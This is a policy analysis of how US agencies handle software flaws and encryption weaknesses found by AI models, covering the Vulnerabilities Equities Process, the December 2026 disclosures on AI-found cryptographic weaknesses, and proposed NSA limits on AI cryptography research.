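### How agencies decide whether to keep a flaw

The government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. That year, a news outlet reported that the NSA had known about and exploited a serious flaw called Heartbleed. Intelligence officials denied the report and revealed the process to support their denial. They did not mention that agencies had failed to follow the process properly for its first few years. The newsletter Zero Day tells this history in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

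The current public rules are in the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter. A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. A badly configured device does not qualify. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method does not fit the process well, because the process is designed for products that someone can patch.

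An Equities Review Board makes the decisions. Its members come from ten departments and agencies:

- the Office of Management and Budget
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the Treasury
- the State Department
- the Justice Department, including the FBI
- the Department of Homeland Security
- the Energy Department
- the Department of Defense (now War), including the NSA and Cyber Command
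- the Commerce Department
- the CIA

The NSA, the agency with perhaps the most to gain from keeping flaws secret, is also the secretariat. It receives submissions, circulates them and keeps the records, but this role does not let it decide cases alone.

An agency that finds a flaw sends the secretariat a description and recommends whether to disclose or withhold the flaw. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five to respond. If the agencies cannot agree, the board votes. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to tell the software's maker. Otherwise, the board reviews the flaw every year, and must reconsider within one business day if the government learns that criminals or a foreign adversary are exploiting it.

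The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. On the defensive side, the board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to discover the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. On the intelligence side, it considers what intelligence the flaw could produce, whether agencies have another way to get it, and whether disclosure would expose a source or method. It also weighs relations with industry and with foreign governments.

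These questions are sensible, but many have no reliable answer. Moussouris, who used to work at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even a software maker often cannot know how many medical devices or bank machines contain a piece of its code. The board can also choose an option between full disclosure and silence, such as warning selected organisations or limiting how agencies use the flaw.

Some flaws never reach the board because the charter makes exceptions for partner agreements and sensitive operations. The details are in a classified annex. Zero Day describes two such exceptions under the earlier rules, for flaws that an agency bought under a non-disclosure agreement and flaws that a foreign government shared under a memorandum of understanding. Agencies must report these flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have.

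The government has published very little about the results of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). In fiscal year 2023 it disclosed 39 flaws through the process, ten of which it had withheld in earlier years, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The office could not say how many of the flaws the makers had patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. It also did not publish the number of flaws that agencies kept secret, so the public cannot check officials' past statements that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review.

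### Is the charter still in force?

The 2017 charter probably still governs the vulnerabilities equities process, though the evidence is indirect. In August 2026 the U.S. Code's *Reports on intelligence community participation in vulnerabilities equities process of Federal Government* still defined the process by that charter "or any successor document", and no successor appears to be public. The code requires annual reports to Congress, but the process itself is only policy, so a president can change it without new legislation as long as the congressional intelligence committees are told. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher and former CISA strategist, told Zero Day that he could imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies kept flaws secret unless they had a reason to disclose them. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

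The National Cyber Director's role is even less clear. The charter puts the process under the White House cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor". Bolton abolished that post about six months after the charter, well before Congress created the Director's. Cairncross could have claimed to be the equivalent successor, but so could a senior cyber official on the National Security Council staff, and Zero Day describes the council as the overseer. No published document seems to settle the question or give the Director's office a seat on the board, though the president could assign him to oversee the process.

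### Five hundred flaws

Suppose that Heron, the fictional model from Larkfield, finds 500 flaws in widely used software around the time of its government review. Who learns about them depends mostly on who was using Heron.

Larkfield's engineers found 300 of the flaws before the review began. The equities process does not cover these, because the government does not know about them. The order does not require Larkfield to tell anyone, but the company can report them directly to the software makers, as AI developers commonly do. The makers would then be the first to hear about them.

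The position is less clear if Larkfield reports the 300 flaws to Gold Eagle instead. The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw, and a company's report could fit that description. An agency would gain little by withholding a flaw that Larkfield could report directly to the software's maker, and companies would stop reporting if they found out about the withholding. The more realistic risk, which Section 2(d) does not address, is that the NSA uses some of the flaws during the weeks before a patch is ready.

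NSA testers found the other 200 while they had access to Heron, and 180 of these were new to the agency. Those 180 are government discoveries even though a company's model found them, so they should enter the equities process. The NSA would submit them to a secretariat that it runs, and under the charter it need only do so as soon as practicable. If everyone agreed to disclose, the software makers would learn of them within about three weeks of submission. But 180 flaws is more than four times as many as the government disclosed in all of fiscal 2023, and a board that normally meets once a month would struggle to examine each one properly.

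Larkfield might be able to avoid the problem by contract. The order allows for "use, and nondisclosure requirements" when a developer gives the government access to a covered model, so Larkfield could ask the NSA to promise to report every flaw it finds using Heron to the maker of the affected software. But an agreement that bound the NSA to keep everything about the review confidential could have the opposite effect, because the agency might argue that the flaws fell under the exception for partner agreements. Outsiders cannot tell whether that argument would work, because the annex is classified.

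Who learns of the flaws also depends on where Heron runs. If the NSA uses it on Larkfield's computers, the company's logs may record the same 180 flaws, and Larkfield could report them without waiting for the board. If the NSA runs Heron on its own machines, only the agency would know about the flaws.

The NSA already knew about the remaining 20 flaws, which the board had let it keep secret in earlier years. Heron has now found them too, and the trusted partners will get Heron on 24 February. The charter requires the board to reconsider a withheld flaw every year or when somebody exploits it, but has no rule for when a model finds the flaw but nobody exploits it. The NSA could ask for an early review, and clearly should in this case.

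The example is plausible, given that the NSA has reportedly tested Mythos on Microsoft's software. CPO Magazine mentions reports that CISA has also used the model to look for weaknesses in government code and networks. Government code often includes commercial and open-source components, so a search meant only to protect an agency could find flaws that affect everyone who uses those components.

### Will rivals find the same flaws anyway?

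An agency that keeps a software flaw secret is betting that nobody else will find it soon. Many people argue that AI has made this a bad bet, because China or a criminal group could run a similar model and find many of the same flaws.

The older evidence partly supported the agencies. A 2017 study by RAND, a research organisation, found that zero-day exploits in a private collection stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years, according to WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*. The study also estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used duplicate reports of flaws in browsers and other popular software to estimate that others would find 15 to 20% of flaws within a year.

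Neither estimate applies neatly to the NSA. The exploits RAND studied came from professionals who wanted them to last, while the second study covered software that many researchers examine at once. Both also miss anyone who finds a flaw and keeps it secret, as a rival intelligence service would, so the true rates were probably higher, even before AI.

There are good reasons to think that AI has raised them further. Google told the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) in June that attackers were already finding flaws with models weaker than the newest ones by adding a "harness", software that gives the model tools and organises its work. The security company Forescout found that Claude Opus 4.6 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, could both find and exploit flaws without elaborate instructions. In the same research, it discovered four zero-days in OpenNDS, a program that manages logins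 to public Wi-Fi networks, including one that its analysts had missed in an earlier manual review. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind American models in cyber skill, which also suggests that a free model may be able to find within months a flaw that only the best model can find today.

A more direct test would be whether different models find the same flaws. State of AI, an aggregator site, reports that the security firm Aisle used older, cheaper public models to find some of the flaws that Mythos had found. This is fairly weak evidence, because Aisle already knew the flaws existed, and a rival starting from nothing would not.

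The number of flaws also affects how likely another country is to find one that the NSA holds. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that today's models could find, and a Chinese team finds 100 of them. If those 100 are a random sample, there is a 10% chance that they include any particular flaw the NSA holds. If models tend to find the same flaws, the chance could be much higher. Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how much frontier models' findings overlap, although the NSA could make one by running several models on software in which it already holds flaws.

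The intelligence agencies reply that some targets are worth the risk. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes Rob Joyce, who argued that the government needed some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise go unchecked. Joyce was the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the charter came out and had earlier led the NSA's hacking unit. Better AI does not remove the need for intelligence on Russia or China, and an agency that disclosed every flaw it found would have to gather that intelligence by other methods.

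Disclosure has also become riskier. According to Schneier on Security (2026), models are good at working out a flaw from the patch that fixes it, so attackers can have an exploit as soon as an update comes out. A hospital that takes three months to install updates may be in more danger after disclosure than before. That is a strong argument for secrecy only if the flaw would otherwise stay hidden, because if a rival is likely to find it anyway, secrecy also leaves the hospital in danger, and without a patch to install.

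AI also means the NSA loses less when it discloses a flaw, at least until defenders have repaired so many that useful ones become scarce. A flaw that once took a skilled team months to find was hard to replace, but an agency with a strong model can start looking for another the same day.

On balance, AI strengthens the case for disclosure, but much more for some flaws than for others. It adds little to the case for disclosing a flaw in a foreign military device whose code almost nobody outside that country can get. The case is close to overwhelming for a flaw in common software that Heron found without expert help, because anyone who gets Heron can find it too. If the NSA kept such a flaw secret until 24 February, it would gain a few weeks of use, but the software's maker would lose those weeks for writing a patch.

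## What the agencies disclosed about AI and encryption in late 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but withheld almost everything else. A program's maker can patch a flaw that a model finds in it, but when the mathematics behind an encryption method is weak, everyone who uses the method has to replace it, which can take years. The announcement is the clearest public case of the agencies deciding how much to reveal about what models can do, because outsiders can read and compare the statements.

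### What public-key encryption protects

When a customer logs in to a bank, public-key encryption lets the browser and the bank agree on a secret over a network that strangers can watch. The bank publishes one key and keeps a related one private. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message or check the bank's signature, but only the private key can unlock the message or produce the signature. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists passwords, calls, chats, Wi-Fi networks, cars and electrical grids among the things cryptography protects.

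The two keys are linked by a calculation that is easy in one direction and very hard in the other. In RSA, a method from 1978, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Multiplying 101 by 113 is easy, but finding the two primes that give 11,413 takes longer. With numbers hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method can find the primes on an ordinary computer.

Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different one-way calculation from RSA and needs much shorter keys. The best published general attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps against a 256-bit curve and 2¹⁹² against a 384-bit one. Nobody has proved that either RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography is secure. People trust them because mathematicians have failed to break them, and have been working on factoring for about 350 years, according to Steven Bellovin's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026).

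A large enough quantum computer could break both methods, though nobody has built one. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and is meant to withstand such a machine. NIST published its first standards for it in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, hide secrets in lattices, grids of points in very many dimensions. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, explains that these grids are easy to navigate with the secret key and very hard without it. Lattices use different mathematics from RSA and elliptic curves, so an attack on either of those does not automatically work on lattices.

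Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a way to break the encryption. A new encryption method protects only what people send after they adopt it, so every year of delay leaves more messages that a future attack could expose.

The government was therefore already pushing organisations to switch. In June Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which is separate from the order on testing frontier models. It gave agencies until 2035 to finish switching, but set deadlines of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures in their most important systems. On 1 October the NSA announced measures for national security systems under the order, citing the threat from quantum computers.

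### Anthropic's lattice papers

Rumours of an AI breakthrough against encryption began circulating in late November, about ten days before Knodel (2026) described them in *How to Respond Not if but When*. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, based on work by unreleased Claude models. The company had shared the results with outside cryptographers on 16 November and with the government before publication.

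Those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) identifies the main result as a "quasi-polynomial" quantum attack on some problems involving structured lattices, the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. "Quasi-polynomial" describes how fast the work grows as keys get longer. For example, an exponential attack might take 2ⁿ steps for a key of size n, and a quasi-polynomial attack might take n to the power log₂ n. Doubling n from 256 to 512 would multiply the work of the exponential attack by 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number, but that of the quasi-polynomial attack by only about 131,000. Longer keys would therefore add much less protection than cryptographers had thought.

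The computation an attack needs can grow slowly with key size and still be impractical at the sizes people use. CIRG found that Anthropic's attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far out of reach, and called its scale "galactic". It also needs a large quantum computer. Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but have less structure for attackers to exploit.

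Anthropic said the papers had no practical consequences for today's security but had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, though it does not know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the switch, since a far smaller quantum computer could break the older methods. It also recommends designing systems so that their owners can replace any one method quickly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

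Two days after the papers on the new encryption methods came out, the agencies warned about some of the encryption already in use and told people to move to the new methods. A reader who confused the warning with the papers could easily conclude that the new methods were the broken ones.

### Two statements on one day

Anthropic and OpenAI had already told the government privately about the other findings. They date the findings only to "recent months" and say they reported them promptly. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) cites a Reuters source who said Anthropic's cryptography research had been in a "holding pattern" since October, which suggests the talks had started by then.

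In their joint statement on 2 December, ONCD, the NSA and CISA wrote that American AI companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". Their current assessment, made in consultation with the companies, was that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography", but the agencies urged industry and government to upgrade quickly.

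The NSA sounded more worried in its own press release that day. It advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA wrote that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, present "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

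Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They are compatible, because a threat can be significant without being immediate, especially for an agency that must protect secrets for decades. But the NSA did not explain this, and someone who read only one statement would have got a very different impression from someone who read only the other.

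### The migration guidance

In technical guidance published alongside its press release, the NSA tells operators to record which encryption methods each system uses. They should look particularly for methods it has not approved for national security systems, such as most elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Operators should then replace what they find with the post-quantum standards. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA's latest rules already had a deadline of 1 January.

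For systems that cannot switch immediately, the guidance allows RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, or P-384, as the basis for the certificates that computers use to check each other's identity. It also allows "hybrid" key exchange, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA had previously recommended against hybrids, according to *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026).

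Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, inferred from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agency reported no big advance in building quantum computers.

His argument is reasonable, but the list is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that none of the listed methods was approved for national security systems, and that the guidance does not describe any of them as broken or weakened. The NSA could have published much the same list without any new discovery. The policy change on hybrids is better evidence that the agency was in a hurry, but it does not show which method worried the agency.

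### What the companies added

Late on 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle said in a joint statement that they "strongly support" the guidance, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The statement did not identify the discoveries.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published their own statement. They confirmed that the discoveries the government had mentioned were weaknesses their researchers had separately found while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses had nothing to do with Anthropic's lattice papers. This settled the biggest point of confusion, which the agencies could have settled in one sentence three days earlier.

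| Subject | What the agencies or companies published | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI | Which models |
| Systems affected | "Some of the cryptography that protects the internet"; NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected | Which methods, key sizes or products |
| The weaknesses | They are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed | How the attacks work and what they would cost |
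| Timing | The companies found them in "recent months" and reported them "promptly" | The exact dates |
| Danger | No immediate threat to the public; no "immediate and widespread threat" | The reasoning behind these assessments |
| What to do | Move to the post-quantum standards sooner | How urgent each kind of system is |

The companies' reassurance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agencies had consulted the companies before making their own assessment. According to Tsai, British officials also told The Register that there was an undisclosed issue but no immediate threat. They may have reached that view independently, but nobody has published the evidence for it.

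The wording also leaves some possible attacks unaddressed. Valsorda notes that a threat could be immediate without being widespread if only a few organisations could afford the attack. The companies' phrase, "an immediate threat to the public", also does not cover every possible target. Neither phrase is evidence that anyone can carry out such an attack today.

### How people reacted

The coverage was contradictory, sometimes within a single article. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) began with the government's warning that models were getting closer to cracking modern encryption, then reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had done so. Two accurate headlines followed the statement of 5 December: Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption* (MacDonald, 2026)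 and, a day later, CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026).

People with inside knowledge made the confusion worse. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, posted that his company had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal". He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. That advice seems to conflict with the NSA's guidance, which accepts RSA as a stopgap. Prince later told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) describes this as walking back his statement. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

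Bitcoin's owners had particular reason to worry because they authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that bitcoin was at a two-year low on 3 December. On 5 December, after the companies' statement, it rose about 3%, from $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Traders evidently did not find the statement very reassuring, which is understandable because it did not say whether bitcoin's signatures were affected. However, bitcoin's price moves for many reasons, so it is a poor measure of how well the agencies communicated.

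Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. This is the best public evidence that the findings are serious, because the companies know what their models found and a rushed migration is expensive and risky. But it is weak evidence that the public disclosure worked, since both companies already knew the details.

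The disclosure prompted some people without that knowledge to act. Valsorda, whose work affects a great deal of software, wrote on the first day that he was discussing how to drop 256-bit curves for key exchange as soon as possible wherever he had the authority. It is too early to know whether ordinary companies have followed.

### The case that the agencies said too little

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that the lack of solid information caused a panic, and that upgrading computer systems in a panic is expensive. Soghoian compares the likely result to the repairs before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. He warns that hurried changes to networks can take important systems offline, and cites a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration.

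A company with limited staff has to decide what to replace first. A maker of electronic door locks, for example, might use a 256-bit curve to verify software updates on chips too weak to run ML-DSA. It needs to know whether to switch to a larger curve, use RSA or redesign the chip. The NSA's guidance offers an answer, but the agency wrote it mainly for classified and military networks. SMBlog warns that the NSA probably worries about different threats than the reader does, because some of the agency's secrets must stay secret for 75 years or more, and few people care whether their shopping history stays private that long.

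NIST sets the civilian standards and would have been the natural source of advice for everyone else, but it did not sign the joint statement. NIST (2026) published its own short statement late on 3 December, in which it said it was confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring older methods. But its statement referred to the research Anthropic had reported, apparently the lattice papers, and Soghoian notes that it did not seem to address the private discoveries.

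Soghoian also asks whether the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the companies found them. No public evidence shows that it did, though its codebreakers would have had a reason to keep quiet. Many cryptographers distrust the NSA, yet it was the most useful source of technical information that week. Soghoian thinks the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST should speak for the government instead of the NSA.

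### The case that they said too much

The announcement confirmed to every rival that some encryption now in use has an unpublished weakness and that AI can find it. A mathematician who knows that an answer exists has much more reason to keep looking. The companies then disclosed that they had found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third laboratory with a similar model might do so too. The guidance may also have helped rivals decide where to look, whether or not Valsorda read it correctly.

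The warning also alarmed millions of people who could do little except install updates. Knodel argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. She is mainly discussing the rumours about the lattice work, which made a theoretical result sound like a disaster, but her argument also applies here. The agencies could have shortened the official deadlines quietly, briefed the main software makers, and announced the discoveries once most browsers and servers had switched.

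Waiting is a problem because switching takes the cooperation of thousands of organisations, and most of them will not spend the money without a reason. Rumours were already circulating, and a secret shared with at least two AI companies, several governments and Cloudflare would probably have leaked. Meanwhile, anyone recording encrypted traffic would have collected more of it. The companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

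The agencies were probably right to disclose the discoveries and to withhold the methods. Whether they should have named the affected encryption is harder to judge, because naming it would have helped defenders set priorities but also helped attackers choose a target. They could have avoided much of the confusion, without revealing anything sensitive, by stating on 2 December that the discoveries were unrelated to the lattice papers, explaining why "significant" and "not immediate" were both accurate, and having NIST publish the NSA's list of stopgaps for civilian use.

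### The National Cyber Director's part

ONCD's name comes first on the joint statement, ahead of the NSA's and CISA's. Much of the text is about coordination, which is the job Congress gave the National Cyber Director. The agencies promise that the administration will bring together AI developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and infrastructure operators, and substantially increase its engagement with companies in finance, energy, healthcare and other critical sectors. The technical advice came from the NSA, and ONCD does not appear to have published any of its own.

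Readers cannot tell from the order of the names who wrote the statement or who decided what to leave out. The companies say they consulted closely with "the US government" on what to disclose and when, but they don't name an office. ONCD may have argued for disclosing more, for disclosing less, or only for issuing the statement jointly.

Judging by what the public saw, the coordination partly succeeded. Three agencies agreed on one text, and eight large companies supported the government's guidance within hours. But the NSA released a more alarming statement the same day, and the next day NIST released one that seemed to be about different research. The Director could not have blocked either statement.

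## Whether the NSA should restrict AI research on cryptography

Four days after the agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some widely used encryption, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on such research. The story, which ran in Pakistan as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. They described three possible rules:

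- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Commercial users would face limits on using AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking.

The NSA had shared its proposals with the companies, the sources said. Reuters could not establish whether the government meant them as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

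### The reported pauses

Reuters' sources also said that three companies had already paused AI-powered cryptography research because the NSA asked them to.

| Company | Reported start of the pause | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October | One of Reuters' two sources |
| Google | November, when work came "to a standstill" | Both of Reuters' sources |
| OpenAI | No firm date | The Information on 30 November; the New York Times on 3 December |

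According to Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, The Information first reported that OpenAI had held back from AI research on cryptography, and the New York Times then attributed pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to the NSA. The pauses the Times described were not a complete halt, since the NSA also asked the companies to confine any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to Faisal's (2026) summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

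Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the companies stopped in October and November but that the order to stop came in December, which cannot be right. Anthropic published its lattice papers at the end of November, so its pause either did not cover that work or allowed the company to finish it.

VandeHei reports that the administration asked for a pause but says it is unclear whether every company agreed. Barrett noted that the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December. The agency's denial that it was slowing AI is weak evidence against them, because an agency could ask three companies to stop one line of research without slowing AI in general.

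OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming the arrangement. He said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" claimed the right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds and "who sees what when". He did not give a date or describe a request from the NSA. But several news organisations with their own sources agree on the main point, so the NSA probably did ask, and at least some of the companies probably stopped.

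### The argument for restriction

The NSA does not seem to have published a case for the proposals. The best one has four premises:

1. Some of the findings would be dangerous in a rival's hands.
2. Rivals do not already have them.
3. Secrecy can last long enough for important systems to move to new encryption.
4. The time gained is worth more than the research lost.

The first premise is probably true. Anthropic and OpenAI are replacing their own encryption years ahead of schedule, and VandeHei reports that the companies told officials they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. But cryptography research also includes designing new codes and checking whether the ones people are moving to are sound. The danger is a reason to control working attacks on encryption that people still use, which are a small part of the field.

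Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say much about the second premise, and perhaps nobody inside them can either. A Chinese laboratory that had found the same weaknesses would have good reason to keep them secret. Anthropic and OpenAI found theirs separately, so a third developer may have done so too. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and complained that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. That comparison is a little misleading, because Anthropic's models presumably kept improving while the cryptography work was on hold. But a rival can catch up on a particular problem if nobody in America is working on it.

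Two past discoveries give some evidence of how long this kind of secret lasts. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's GCHQ, worked out the encryption method now called RSA in 1973. Three researchers at MIT found it independently four years later. In 1974 IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers by comparing how they scramble slightly different messages, and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Two Israeli researchers published it about 16 years later. Both secrets lasted for years at a time when very few people outside governments worked on codes and machines could not do the mathematics for them.

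The third premise looks much weaker today. If Chinese models trail in cryptography by four months, the gap CAISI measured in cyber skill, a Chinese model could match by February what Anthropic's models could do when its pause began in October. The gap may well be longer, since the American findings came from unreleased models. But even Anthropic and OpenAI need until the first half of 2027 to switch, and the government's most important systems have until 2030 or 2031. Secrecy might protect the organisations that switch fastest, but it is very unlikely to last until the slowest are ready.

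The NSA could answer that a few months of secrecy are still worth having, so the fourth premise matters most. How much a pause would harm defenders depends on which research stops. If researchers stop refining an attack on an old method that everyone plans to abandon, defenders lose little. If they also stop testing the lattice-based replacements, the government will be urging everyone to adopt new encryption while some of the best tools for finding its faults go unused. The independent panel that assessed Anthropic's lattice papers expected researchers to improve the attack soon. It would be much better to learn of a serious improvement before the world finishes switching than afterwards.

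### The objections, and a reply for the NSA

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She wants AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers to work more closely together, and accepts that defenders may need time before a dangerous result becomes public. She opposes a slowdown because people come to trust encryption by watching experts fail to break it, and because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

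Her company, Duality Technologies, sells products that compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. This technology generally relies on lattices, so she has a commercial interest in their reputation for security. However, that interest would more naturally lead her to oppose publicising attacks than to favour more research.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement of 5 December, while apparently observing the pause. In it, they also said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies were therefore already following a version of the NSA's second proposal. They seem to object more to limits on their own research than to limits on their customers.

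Christopher Soghoian, the security researcher who criticised the agencies' announcement, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would freely do the work that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He also saw a problem with giving the NSA the first look, because the agency both attacks and defends and outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots", as Wheatley quotes him.

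The best example of this second point is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST made a standard in 2006. Computers need random numbers to create keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2007 two Microsoft employees, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly that whoever had chosen certain constants in the generator could have built in a way to predict its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 exposed the NSA's influence on the standard, and NIST later withdrew it (Castro 2026, *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*). Under a first-look rule, a company whose AI found such a flaw would have to tell the agency suspected of planting it before telling anyone else.

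Castro, who works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also cites the Clipper Chip of 1993. The Clinton administration wanted this device to encrypt communications while letting the government hold the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the plan eventually failed. Most of Castro's history concerns a different dispute, over governments trying to read people's messages, but Blaze's discovery shows that an outsider can find a mistake that the government's own experts missed or left alone.

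The clearance rule has even fewer defenders. US AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or have to stop doing the work. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could be barred from seeing their own research once the government classified it. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that both leading companies and independent experts think controls on research would harm national security.

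The NSA's best reply is that slowing American research could delay others in making the same discoveries, even though, as Goldwasser says, it will not *prevent* those discoveries. The delay would be valuable while banks and hospitals are still switching. VandeHei reports that officials feared China could steal the American work. A rival that steals an attack gets it at once, while one that has to find it must spend researchers' time and scarce computing power, and might look in the wrong place. Restricting access also leaves fewer people to bribe, hack or recruit.

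The risk of theft is a good reason to guard the findings closely, but a much weaker reason to stop the research, since a company can keep a completed attack on isolated computers while it looks for others. The Times says the NSA asked for a small, well-protected team, which would address most of that risk. The team should be able to include foreign cryptographers whom the company has vetted, and it should keep testing the new standards. Giving the NSA early notice also seems reasonable if NIST and a few outside cryptographers get the same notice on the same day. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process does not provide for this shared notice, and it fits mathematical weaknesses badly.

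Limits on customers are harder to judge. A model that refuses to help break RSA protects everyone, but the limits would not apply to Chinese open-weight models. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) warns that the plan would cut academic researchers off from AI tools for studying encryption. Companies could reduce this harm by giving vetted academics fuller access, as they already do for security professionals.

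### What law could support the rules?

Democracy Now! says the NSA "directed" the companies to limit their research, while Reuters says the agency asked them to. The difference matters because the NSA needs no legal power to ask, but it has no general power to direct a private company's research.

The pauses appear to rest on consent, and the NSA could get its first look the same way. A contract would be firmer, because if the NSA paid a company to study encryption, it could require cleared staff and early reports. A contract may also be the easiest way to make the results classifiable. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. Mathematics that a company does for itself, with its own money, does not ordinarily qualify. A company that accepted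 government control over its findings could therefore make them classifiable, and some of its own researchers might then lose access to them.

The Commerce Department, not the NSA, runs export controls. The regulations already cover some code-breaking technology, and showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. Commerce could therefore require licences before foreign staff worked on sensitive attacks. This would achieve part of what a clearance rule would, without vetting American staff.

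Export controls exempt fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The exemption applies only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A company that agrees to keep its findings secret at the NSA's request could therefore weaken its best defence against export controls on those findings. The June letter against Anthropic's models showed that Commerce is willing to stretch its export control powers, though lawyers doubted the letter's legality.

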